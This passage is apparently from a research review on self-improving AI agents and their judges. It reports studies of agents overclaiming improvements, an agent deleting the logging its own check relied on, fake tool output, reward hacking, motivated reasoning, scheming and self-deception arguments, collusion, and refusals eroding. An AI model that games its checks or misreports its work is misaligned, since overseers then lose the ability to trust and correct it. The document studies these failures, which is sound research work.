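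In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and a judge accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, while the system undid rejected ones. The agent, the task and the limit of six cycles stayed the same, but the researchers used three kinds of judge:

- **The agent's own report.** The system accepted any change that the agent had actually made and given a reason for.
- **A stronger model.** It read the complete files, the exact edits, the agent's summary and its own earlier verdicts, but never the sign-up counts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence and reject by default, and warned that decorative additions could make the page too heavy.
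- **The sign-up count.** A program accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

With three runs for each judge, there were 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. The table shows what each judge did with the 18 changes it saw. The pages started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

| Judge | Accepted among changes with no gain or a loss | Accepted among real gains | Highest sign-ups reached | Final sign-ups |
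|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Sign-up count | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The rule used by the judge in the last row guarantees its perfect record, so that record isn't a discovery. The experiment measured how badly the other two judges did without the count.

One run with the agent's own report shows how the losses came about. In the first three cycles, the agent removed unnecessary steps and rewrote a dull landing page, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. It then added text about the product's popularity, an email box and a customer's testimonial. Such additions are commonly recommended for landing pages, but each one reduced sign-ups slightly, and the run ended with 91. The agent recorded six improvements in a row. Its early changes fixed obvious faults, so the edits that looked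 sensible also worked. Once those faults were gone, how sensible an edit looked was a poor guide to whether it worked.

The stronger model accepted harmful changes and rejected useful ones. It accepted a redesigned header with a list of benefits, praising the change as clean, but sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites that would have raised sign-ups by 15 and 16 because it thought they had broken some links. Overall, 44% of the changes it accepted did harm, and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements.

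These numbers are too small to show that the stronger model could tell good changes from bad ones at all. A judge that picked nine of the 18 changes at random would do at least as well about 32% of the time.

### What the judge can see

In the control task, the agent again edited a page, but success meant meeting five written requirements that the judges could check from the files alone: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and 40 to 80 words of text.

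The stronger model now made no mistakes. It accepted every change that met another requirement and rejected the polishing the agent kept doing after meeting them all. The agent's own report was still useless as a check, since half of the changes accepted because of it achieved nothing. So having the evidence available was not enough if the judge never looked at it.

Park and Choi conclude that the information available to a judge matters more than the judge's ability. The stronger model could work out the size of the page and count its words, but the files didn't show how much these affected sign-ups. An experienced web designer would have had the same difficulty. In three further runs, the researchers told the agent only whether its change had been accepted based on the sign-up count, not the count itself. The agent finished with an average of 110.0 sign-ups, almost as many as the 113.0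 it reached with the numbers. The benefit seems to have come mainly from rejecting harmful changes, though three runs are too few to rule out a smaller benefit from the extra information.

The researchers chose the simulator's weights, and with different ones a testimonial might have helped, so one could object that they built in this result. They reply that real websites have the same problem, and cite research on online experiments in which about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to help or did harm. This research is a good reason to expect a gap between plausible and effective changes, but the size of the gap in their experiment depends on their weights.

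They also changed the definition behind their main comparison. Their original plan counted an accepted change as false progress only if it had exactly zero effect. By that definition all three judges scored zero, because every bad change that the first two accepted on the main task had reduced sign-ups. Including harmful changes makes sense, but the headline result now uses a different measure from the one they registered. They also got the control result only after fixing the judge, which had seen only part of its input in an earlier version. In that version, 17% of the changes it accepted on this task had achieved nothing.

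This is a small pilot with one agent model, one stronger judge and one main task. It supports the conclusion for work whose results don't appear in the files, but it doesn't show how much better a different judge would do. Real sign-ups are noisy and may take weeks to respond to a change, so a rule that accepts only immediate gains could reject a good change because of bad luck. The rule would also reject routine maintenance and any change that must make things worse before it improves them.

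Even an accurate count can reward the wrong thing. When the agent removed the step where users confirm their email address, simulated sign-ups rose by seven. The stronger model, acting as judge, had objected that this would only add unverified accounts. Its objection was scored as a mistake, but the owner of a real website might have agreed with it.

### A check the agent could edit

An agent that can change its own code may also be able to change the evidence that a check relies on, as happened in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The system started with a simple coding agent that produced modified versions of itself. It tested each version and kept the working ones in an archive, from which better-scoring agents were more likely to produce the next generation. The language model inside the agent stayed the same.

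Much of the progress was real. Over 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The best version also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a separate coding test that was not used to select it, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

The researchers then used the same method on a different problem. When the input became very long, the agent's language model sometimes wrote a tool call and the tool's reply as ordinary text instead of using the tool. In one example, it wrote a record of six passing tests, although no test had run, and said it had fixed the problem and verified the fix.

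To detect this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding such imitations, and up to 2 if it also used tools whenever it called the model. One version scored 1.67 without cheating. Its predecessors had improved the logging, then tried fixes such as deleting invented tool results from the text.

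Another version got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the check had nothing to find. A comment in the new code described the change as a switch to a structured format. The model may have been only tidying up, since the scoring would reward the change whatever the reason for it. The researchers discovered the removal by looking at the code.

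The functions that searched for the markers were already hidden from the agent while it modified itself. According to the researchers, this kind of gaming was more frequent when the agent could see those functions, but they give no figures. Hiding them seems to have reduced the gaming but did not prevent it. The agent could still edit the code that produced the markers, so this was not an external check. The experiment would have needed a record of tool calls stored where the agent could not write. Each agent also faced only three tasks, which is very few for detecting a fault that comes and goes.

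### Can models judge research progress?

Research is harder to judge than a sign-up page because the results may take months and success can be difficult to define. Anthropic's April 2026 project avoided much of this difficulty by choosing a problem with a numerical score. The problem was to train a strong model using only the labels supplied by a weaker one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

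PGR = (accuracy of the trained strong model − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy of the strong model trained on true labels − accuracy of the weak model)

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They chose their own experiments and shared findings through a forum. They had no access to the true labels and sent their predictions to a separate server that returned the score. The agents recovered 97% of the gap on a task of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, while two human researchers recovered 23%. The researchers spent their seven days tuning four existing methods, so the comparison does not show what they could have invented with as much time and computing power as the agents had.

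The server kept the agents from simply declaring success, but they still found ways to raise the score without solving the intended problem. On maths questions, they noticed that the most frequent answer was often correct, so they didn't need the weak model's labels. On coding questions, they grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones. The researchers had used several models to prevent this kind of shortcut. Because of these shortcuts, they relied on the chat task for the main result and used maths and coding to test whether methods from the chat task worked elsewhere.

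The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, and some repeated a method with different random starting points and kept the best result. If each score has a random error of about two points, the best of 100 equally good submissions will look about five points better than it really is. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

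Tests on other data give a better idea of how much real progress there was. The best method, which had recovered 97% of the gap, also worked on maths and coding, while another worked on maths but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had recovered 78% of the gap and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The model improved by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they drew out the model's existing knowledge poorly, and they didn't try richer ways of doing so. The result therefore leaves open whether the best method would have transferred.

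In this project the agents could test an idea within hours, but researchers often have to choose between ideas before any results exist. Anthropic tested part of this skill by having a Claude judge compare next steps suggested by models with the researchers' own. The judge could see how the real session had ended, so it had some outside evidence about the researcher's choice. But nobody had carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge had to guess how it would have turned out.

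## Can a learning system deceive itself, or is it only mistaken?

Park and Choi's web agent kept claiming improvements that the sign-up counts did not support. It may just have been mistaken, in which case it needed better information. But a system can also keep a false view of its own success because holding that view earns reward, and then better information may not help until someone changes the reward. When a person does something like this, it is usually called self-deception. Philosophers disagree about what self-deception involves, and some of their accounts fit a machine much better than others.

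### Self-deception in people

The traditional approach treats self-deception as lying to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that follow. The static paradox is that self-deceivers must believe two contradictory things at once, because a liar knows the truth and the victim believes the falsehood. The dynamic paradox is that they must also carry out a plan to fool someone who already knows the plan.

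The philosopher Donald Davidson kept the idea that self-deception is intentional but tried to remove its paradoxes. His 1986 essay, collected in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004), describes Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor has been discouraging. Carlos knows the evidence suggests he will fail again, but the thought is painful, so he sets out to make himself believe that he will pass. He might look for encouraging evidence or just push the bad signs to the back of his mind. His belief that he will probably fail causes him to form the opposite belief, and the first belief has to remain because it gives him the motive to maintain the second.

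Davidson thought that people can believe something and also believe its opposite, as long as they never combine the two in a single thought, so he supposed that the mind has boundaries between its parts. Other philosophers separate the deceiver from the deceived by time. In one example, an official destroys the records of a crime and forges diary entries, then forgets doing so and sincerely relies on the forgeries a year later. An agent that leaves notes for its successors could produce a similar result, since the version that reads a false note may have no record of why an earlier version wrote it. Davidson did not count such cases as pure self-deception, because the original intention no longer sustains the false belief.

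Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, argues that ordinary self-deception needs neither an intention to deceive nor contradictory beliefs. A wish can affect which facts seem vivid, which explanations come to mind and how hard someone looks for flaws. In one example, Sid is in love with Roz, who refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend. Sid concludes that she is playing hard to get. He never believed the truth and then hid it from himself. According to Mele, four conditions are together enough for self-deception:

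- The belief is false.
- The person's motives bias how they treat the relevant evidence.
- This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way.
- The evidence the person has supports the opposite belief more strongly.

Mele's main evidence includes a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious disease. The women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than those who consumed little, and they didn't need a plan to disbelieve the article. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the difference between heavy and light consumers was much smaller and went the other way. When the article described only modest dangers, heavy consumption no longer made women more sceptical.

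Critics ask why a strong wish biases people's beliefs in some cases and not in others. Mele answers that people guard most carefully against the errors that would harm them most. This answer applies well to machines, because a reward also penalizes some errors more than others.

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that self-deception may have evolved because it helps people deceive others. Liars can give themselves away through shifty eyes or a croaky voice, but people who believe their own falsehoods have nothing to hide. The evidence for this is thin. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy point out that people are poor at detecting lies, so self-deception offers little advantage, and that people seem to trust strong self-deceivers less. Mele adds that a hidden belief in the truth might cause the same telltale signs as a conscious one. If self-deception evolved to fool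 others, it would work better in people who never formed the true belief.

### A test for machines

Nobody knows how to measure an intention or a belief in a neural network with any confidence. A usable test can leave both out and ask three things about a report that a system makes about itself:

- Is the report false?
- Does the system have access to evidence against it?
- Does the falsehood persist because training rewards it?

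The test follows Mele's conditions but replaces the motive with a reward. Like Trivers's theory, it allows a falsehood to persist because of the benefit it brings, whether or not anyone intends it. Davidson would require more, since he thought recognising the truth must itself help cause the false belief.

To count as self-deception, a false report has to be about the system itself. The self-trained model that worked out 68.4 grams and then answered 0 gave a false answer, against the evidence in its own working, because the majority vote rewarded it. It still fails the test for self-deception, because the answer was about sugar and not about the model. The agent that uses a delusion box to fake its reward also fails, because it can do so without making any false report.

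Whether reward is responsible is a question about causes, so it takes at least two training runs to answer. Let R be a reward that favours the falsehood, and R₀ a reward that is indifferent to it but otherwise the same. Then

effect of the reward = P(false report | trained on R) − P(false report | trained on R₀)

where both probabilities come from the same set of cases, with the contrary evidence in view. A positive difference shows that the reward caused some of the false reports. To find out whether it also keeps them going, researchers could correct the reports and resume training. Under R the falsehoods should return, and under R₀ they should not.

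### Plain errors and biased judges

Davidson gives an example of a plain error from a trip to Kenya. He took his park guide for a man and later remarked on how odd it was that the guide had a high voice, wore a skirt and was named Helen. Davidson had all the evidence, but he was not resisting the idea that the guide was a woman, because he had never considered it.

The algebra tutor's inflated score starts as an error of this kind. If the tutor can still give complete answers when asked, it has the knowledge to correct the score. But the flaw in its marking existed before any training, so the reward did not create it. If an engineer then starts to keep whichever version gives itself the highest score, the same false report begins to meet the test for self-deception.

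Biased judges are harder to classify. The models in Ansari's medical study favoured their own answers, but without the doctors' verdicts nobody can say how many of those rankings were wrong. Nobody has shown that training rewarded the preference, either. Psychologists call a bias "cold" if it needs no motive, like the tendency to give too much weight to vivid information. A judge's preference for a familiar style could be cold.

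One way to find out would be to train two copies of the same judge. The first copy's scores would help decide whether its own answers are kept for the next round, while the second copy would score only other models' answers. If the first copy then favoured its own answers more than the second favoured its own, on a new set of answers, the reward would be the likely cause.

### Models that argue for what they were trained to do

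Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, created a conflict between what a reward had taught a model and what its instructions later told it to do. They began with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model, and had it write out its reasoning before each answer. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in five separate settings:

| Behaviour that earned a reward | Instructions at test time |
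|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Consider the user's intent and the risks |
| Recommending a safe option | Prefer the risky option |
| Recommending a risky option | Prefer the safe option |
| Recommending an immediate payoff | Prefer the larger, later payoff |
| Recommending a later payoff | Prefer the immediate payoff |

For each training prompt, the model wrote 16 responses. The researchers trained it to imitate the best-scoring response and avoid the worst-scoring one, and repeated this over ten passes through the data. They penalised badly formatted responses but did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning. They gave the model the new instructions, which they called a constitution, only at test time.

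As training went on, the models followed the constitution less often and spent more of their reasoning explaining why their answers satisfied it. One model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and lead to action against racism. Another was meant to maximize long-term benefit under its constitution, but it took the immediate payoff and reasoned that it might not need the later one in a year. This happened both in models trained towards safe options and in those trained towards risky ones, so the effect does not depend on one side being easier to defend.

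Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion chosen in advance. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misreports how a model reached its answer. A written argument could accurately record a biased process.

To measure the change, the researchers had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also rated 50 examples, and the two scores matched exactly on 27 and were within a point on 46. The researchers also found that the justifications could mislead smaller models used as monitors.

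The evidence is limited because each experiment ran only once, on one small model, with about 60 test prompts. In four of the five settings, the prompt also asked the model which answer it thought was correct before taking it through the constitution, which encourages the model to defend its first answer. With a stricter prompt, the models complied more often, but compliance still declined over training in most settings.

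The results also fall short of the test for self-deception. The models' claims to be following the constitution were often false, and the constitution in the prompt contradicted them. But training rewarded only the models' choices. It could not have rewarded the excuses, because the constitution was absent during training. A language model may just write such excuses when an instruction conflicts with a strong habit. A closer test would include the constitution during training and compare a reward that favours claims of compliance with one that ignores them.

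### What a model's internal states can reveal

Howe and Carroll suggested that probes, programs trained to predict something from a model's internal activity, might detect motivated reasoning more reliably than reading the text. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested probes on a related problem, using hints planted in the prompt instead of reinforcement learning.

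Researchers gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favoured one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model appeared to have already given, or a tag labelling one option as correct. They counted a response as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option when the hint was present. For the probe experiments, they kept only cases where a keyword search found no mention of the hint in the written reasoning.

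At the end of the reasoning, a probe identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, compared with 20% to 25% by chance. It was less accurate on Llama 3.1-8B. In one test on Qwen, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. Another probe, applied before the models wrote anything, predicted which responses would be motivated. Given one motivated response and one that was not, it would rank the motivated one higher 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

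The probe recovered the hint rather than the correct answer to the question. This is evidence about what influenced the model's answer, but it does not show that the model held the truth in one place and denied it in another. The probe could often recover the hint even when the model had resisted it, so a trace of the hint does not prove that the hint decided the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin also leave open whether the features their probes rely on help cause the behaviour.

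Mele raised the same difficulty about an experiment on people. Some participants said that a recording of their own voice was someone else's, while their skin showed the electrical response that usually goes with recognising it. The experimenters concluded that these people held a hidden belief that the voice was their own. Mele replied that a familiar voice may trigger a bodily response more readily than a belief about whose voice it is. Similarly, a signal that a probe can read in a model may not be a belief.

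The possible diagnoses make different predictions, which researchers could test:

| Possible diagnosis | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Point out the evidence the system missed | The false report stops and does not return |
| Bias that no reward sustains | Retrain with a reward that is indifferent to the bias | The bias remains |
| Rewarded falsehood | Correct the report, then resume training under each reward | It returns only when the reward favours it |
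| Hidden influence on an answer | Alter the internal signal that the probe reads | The answer changes too |

A system could fit more than one row. For example, a hidden influence might have begun by accident and persisted because it raised the reward.

### Could selection favour sincere falsehoods?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends Trivers's theory to AI. AI systems differ, developers copy some of their features into later systems, and the more successful designs spread. Suppose developers could read a system's beliefs and make sure it said only what it believed. A system that knew its plan was dangerous would have to admit it, and the developers could stop it, but a system that thought the same plan was safe would pass the check. Over many generations, selection could favour systems that are wrong about themselves in flattering ways.

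This effect would be stronger with a check that catches more lies. Imagine 1,000 systems that would all carry out a dangerous plan, of which 900 know it is dangerous and 100 sincerely think it is safe. A check that catches 95% of lies leaves 45 liars and all 100 sincere systems, so the sincere share rises from 10% to 69%. A check that catches only 10% of lies raises it only to 11%. The objection that people are too bad at spotting lies for Trivers's theory to work could therefore be much weaker for AI if developers learn to read models' internal states well. The better check is still worth having because it leaves 145 dangerous systems instead of 910.

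Hendrycks gives no experimental evidence that AI systems have evolved in this way. Critics of Trivers have objected that disregarding the truth would work as well as self-deception, and this objection also applies to Hendrycks's argument. A model could learn to describe itself as safe without representing whether it is. A check for lies would find nothing, even though the model had not deceived itself.

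In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith expects a similar pressure on AI systems, partly because people will probably examine them for lies even more closely than they examine each other. He asks whether a model that sincerely thought it was aligned could still be a schemer, his term for a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later for itself or other AIs. He compares such a model to a politician who thinks he is running for office to help people when he really wants status.

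Carlsmith decides whether a self-deceived model is a schemer by what it would do. If some process inside it is still pursuing the scheming strategy and would make it seize a chance to escape, it is a schemer whatever it believes about itself. It is not a schemer if it has become so self-deceived that it would no longer look for such a chance or take one. A model's sincere statement that it is safe is therefore weak evidence that it is. He thinks the difference between a lying schemer and a self-deceived one matters mainly for lie detection.

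*Scheming AIs* also considers a false belief that training might create directly. A model may score better in training if it believes that high scores will protect its goals from change. Training could then strengthen this belief even if it is false. If the model also had evidence that its goals were changing, this would be a good candidate for self-deception. But Carlsmith notes that this scenario requires an otherwise intelligent model to be irrational about this one thing, whereas most arguments about dangerous AI assume that the system has accurate beliefs about the world.

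### Self-deception or miscalibration?

A sceptic could say that all of this reads human psychology into a few odd outputs. Carlsmith himself, discussing whether AI systems would care about their future selves, warns that strong conclusions drawn from the human case are "at serious risk of anthropomorphism" without a reason to think that the same causes operate in AI. The warning applies here too, because Kunda's heavy caffeine users had their health to worry about, while the nearest thing to a motive in Howe and Carroll's models was a reward that had changed their weights.

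Davidson's philosophy requires even more for self-deception. In her introduction to his essays, Marcia Cavell explains that, on his view, the fact that a computer's program represents information or goals doesn't show that the computer has them. To have them, it would need a largely rational network of concepts acquired through interaction with the world. Someone who accepts this view can't settle whether a model deceives itself just by looking inside it.

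The cautious alternative is to speak only of miscalibration, the gap between a system's reported success rate and its actual one. The algebra tutor that reports 86% success but achieves 70% is miscalibrated by 16 points. Anyone with an external check can measure this gap and compare it across systems without having to define belief. The term also avoids implying that a small experiment has revealed something about a machine's inner life.

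But we can't tell from a gap alone what caused it, and the remedy depends on the cause. Suppose two tutors both overstate their success by 16 points, one because of a bug in its marking and the other because its training script keeps the version that gives itself the highest score. Correcting the marking once should fix the first tutor, but the second could become overgenerous again within a few rounds. An average gap can also hide harmful errors: a judge that overrates its failures by 20 points and underrates an equal number of successes by 20 has no average error, but it may still pass on the wrong answers as training data. And a bad argument, such as the one for the racist essay, may contain no number to calibrate.

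It therefore makes sense to call any measured gap miscalibration and to reserve "self-deception" for cases where changing the reward changes whether the falsehood survives correction. The term would then describe how training maintains a false report, without implying anything about what the system feels or intends. Howe and Carroll's experiments come closest to such a case, but they varied which choices earned a reward, not whether a false excuse did.

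## Do an agent's goals and safety habits erode as it learns from its own experience?

Howe and Carroll chose which answers to reward, and their models kept justifying those answers after the instructions changed. A self-improving agent learns its habits with less supervision, from whatever its own practice contains. Several research groups have tested whether this practice makes agents less safe or less faithful to their task. Most found that it does, though the effect ranges from a few percentage points to almost half of all cases.

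A worse score after practice can have at least three causes. The agent's learned goal may have changed, in which case we would expect it to pursue the new goal in many different situations. It may have forgotten a habit, such as refusing to write malware, while its goals stayed the same. Or the text it reads before acting (its context) may now include something that works like a new instruction.

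### Self-training on harmless tasks

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after self-training. Most of the self-trained models came from Absolute Zero, the system that sets its own coding tasks. The researchers gave each model harmful requests, such as the 400 in the HarmBench test set, and used a judge model to decide whether the responses were safe. Every self-trained model was less safe than the model it started from.

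To see how the decline unfolded, they repeated Absolute Zero's training for 200 steps on two models with seven billion weights each, and ran HarmBench every 10 steps. The share of safe responses fell gradually, but the published trend lines are smoothed, so they could hide sudden drops.

An agent that operates a computer also lost some safety habits after training on tasks that a tutor model had adapted to the agent's weaknesses. Before the training, it refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterward, it followed those instructions and clicked on the phishing links.

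Shao and colleagues call this forgetting, which is the most likely explanation. The data Absolute Zero generated for itself contained nothing openly harmful, so training did not teach the models to help criminals. But it also gave them no practice at refusing, and because the same weights produce both code and refusals, training on code could weaken the refusals. To show that a model's goal had changed, researchers would need different evidence, such as harmful behaviour that nobody had asked for.

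The study also doesn't show that the damage came from training on *self-made* tasks. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too, according to earlier work cited in *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026). A fairer test would give a second copy of the model the same number of updates on human-written coding tasks. Some of the starting models were base models, not yet trained as assistants, so they probably had fewer refusals to lose.

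Shao's group tried to repair one of the self-trained models with a short round of safety training. The model's share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75% (13 more out of 400), still below its level before self-training.

### Memories of harmless work

An agent can also learn without any change to its weights, by keeping notes on past tasks and reading them before new ones. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through 50 real software bugs three times and write down the strategies that helped. When they tested it on 160 requests for malware, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% without the notes to 54.4% with them, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the notes, the agent did not refuse, but its code did not produce a successful attack.

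The two tests used different prompts, though. The first told the model only that it was a helpful coding assistant. The second also presented the notes as lessons from successful work and invited the model to use them for the current task. When the researchers instead told the model that the notes were "for reference only" and that it must decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9% and successful attacks fell to 13.1%. The wording therefore explains part of the effect, and this experiment doesn't rule out that the rest came from the prompt being longer.

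*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with fixed weights and included a control for length. The models first collected memories from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated home, then faced harmful requests. Unsafe behaviour increased for every model on all three test sets. The table shows results for four of the models on two of those sets.

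| Model | Unsafe in the browser, before | After | Unsafe in the home, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 23% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 77% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

The memories look harmless. In one example, the agent has to pour water from a mug onto an alarm clock and then turn the clock on. Its memories contain advice to focus on the objects it needs, to find an object before using it, and not to worry about unnecessary steps. The advice covers how to finish a task but not when to stop.

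As a control, Zhao and colleagues removed the memories and lengthened the agent's standing instructions by the same amount. GPT-4o then behaved unsafely in 38% of the browser tests, compared with 51% with memories built up during use and 37% with none, so the extra length alone evidently did not cause the increase. But the longer instructions also spelled out the original constraints in more detail, which may have made some agents more careful than usual. In the home tests, for instance, Claude's unsafe rate fell from 30.1% to 26.8%. Unrelated notes of the same length would have been a cleaner comparison.

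Some of the apparent loss of safety came from agents becoming more capable. Three annotators examined the cases where memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the home setting, they attributed 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, to memories that had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. These agents had seemed safe before because they could not produce a valid plan.

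None of the models regained its original level of safety as it added more harmless memories, but most of the harm appeared early. In the longest run, over 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, the unsafe rate rose only from about 52% to 55%. This is evidence that the loss of safety does not reverse on its own, but only weak evidence that it keeps getting worse.

The researchers also mixed in memories of 50 harmful tasks. Memories of refusing these tasks largely prevented the rise in GPT-4o's unsafe behaviour, but the model then completed fewer harmless tasks. Memories of carrying out the harmful tasks made it even less safe.

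In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), agents saved reusable skills from past work, and replacing malicious tasks with harmless ones cut later harm from 13.1% to 1.5%. This seems to contradict the main result, but the study tested agents on harmless tasks, so they did harm only if they retrieved and reused a bad skill. Zhao's group gave its agents harmful requests. Both results can be right if harmless experience makes an agent more willing to obey a harmful request but rarely leads it to do harm unprompted, which would be a weaker habit of refusing rather than a new goal.

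### Refunds that nobody asked for

Memories can also record which actions earned good ratings, which lets an agent choose actions by their past ratings instead of working out what the situation requires. Shao's group wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw three past successes, three past failures and the success rate of each possible action. The seven models tested never behaved unsafely without these memories, but with them they did so in 71.8% of cases on average. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Customer-service agents gave refunds to people who had not requested one. A medical agent whose past reassurances had earned good ratings advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

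In the customer-service version, the prompt defined a successful conversation as one that earned a satisfaction score of at least 90. An agent that hands out refunds is pursuing the goal as written. Its designers also cared about the company's money but left it out of their definition of success. The failure is therefore reward hacking, and the context is enough to explain it. Telling the models to treat the memories as references reduced unsafe choices to 51.4%.

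A longer simulation provides better evidence of change over time, because the agent built up its memories itself. Here the prompt also told it to balance customers' needs with company policy. Its behaviour on ten test questions stayed stable for more than 50 rounds, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. Each answer moves the score by ten points, so the exact timing matters less than the fact that one highly rated mistake could set off the change.

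Averages can hide this kind of accident. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that the damage from persistent updates was concentrated in a small number of an agent's possible histories, so average performance could improve while a few copies of the same agent got much worse.

### When an agent picks the most detailed answer

Shao and colleagues also found that an agent became less safe without new weights or memories. A program called AFlow spent 20 rounds optimising the agent's workflow for coding problems, and settled on one that wrote three answers and chose between them. The agent's refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In one example, the selection step picked a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message, apparently because it was more complete.

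Simple arithmetic shows how much such a preference could matter. If the selecting step never picks a refusal when it has an alternative, the agent refuses only when all three answers are refusals. For independent answers, the probability is

0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

which is close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because three answers from the same model to the same request are unlikely to be independent. Still, it shows how an agent can become much less safe while the model inside it refuses as often as before.

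Adding an instruction to consider safety to the selection step raised refusals only to 13.1%. A similar instruction worked much better against a different risk. Warning Qwen3-235B to reject unsafe software projects raised its rejection rate for those with hidden malicious code from 7% to 69%.

### The tipping process

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied an agent that learns to skip a useful precaution. The agent solves maths problems, and can either use a coding tool or answer directly. The tool costs 0.7 units and a direct answer costs 0.2. A correct answer earns 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one, which gives these payoffs:

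| Outcome | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the tool | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Correct, without the tool | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Wrong, with the tool | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Wrong, without the tool | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Using the tool carries an extra penalty of 0.5 units. On a hard problem, the tool is worth using if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 0.5 ÷ 5.0, or 10 percentage points. On an easy problem, it would have to add about 42 points, so a sensible agent answers easy problems directly.

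The agents first solved up to five easy problems. The researchers then added the agents' choices and payoffs to the prompt and tested the agents on hard problems. The weights stayed fixed throughout. Two of the models had received extra training with the standard methods DPO and GRPO to encourage them to use the tool.

| Model | Tool use, no easy problems first | Tool use, after five | Accuracy, no easy problems first | Accuracy, after five |
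|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The models had learned to skip the tool on easy problems and carried the habit over to hard ones. The extra training helped at first, but after five easy problems both trained models were less accurate than the untrained one.

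Han and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards "self-interested strategies", but the payoffs don't fit that description. On each hard problem, the GRPO-trained model saved an average of 0.20 units by using the tool less but lost 0.70 units by getting fewer answers right, so its average payoff fell from about 2.47 to 1.97. An agent that was only maximizing its reward would have kept using the tool. The model more likely copied the pattern of its recent answers.

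Skipping the tool may not explain most of the lost accuracy. After one easy problem, the DPO-trained model used the tool almost as often as before, but its accuracy had fallen by 9.5 points. The GRPO-trained model's tool use fell from 41% after one easy problem to 22% after four, but its accuracy was 52.2% both times. Perhaps the easy examples also encouraged shorter reasoning. The researchers could have tested this by giving the models a history in which the tool had solved the easy problems.

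These figures show no clear tipping point either, since the GRPO-trained model's tool use declined at every step. A second experiment comes closer to showing one. Eight agents each decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%; if not, it shrank by 20%. Agents that did not collude kept what they had. An agent trying to maximise its expected capital should therefore collude if it thinks the chance of success is above 50%.

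Collusion became more common over three rounds when it needed only two or four agents to succeed. When it needed six or eight, the attempts failed and collusion often almost disappeared. In one run with a threshold of four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. GRPO training had made these models less willing to collude, but the success of collusion outweighed the effect of that training. Their goal need not have changed, because an agent that wants more capital has good reason to collude once it knows that the others will.

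### Keeping to a goal through a long task

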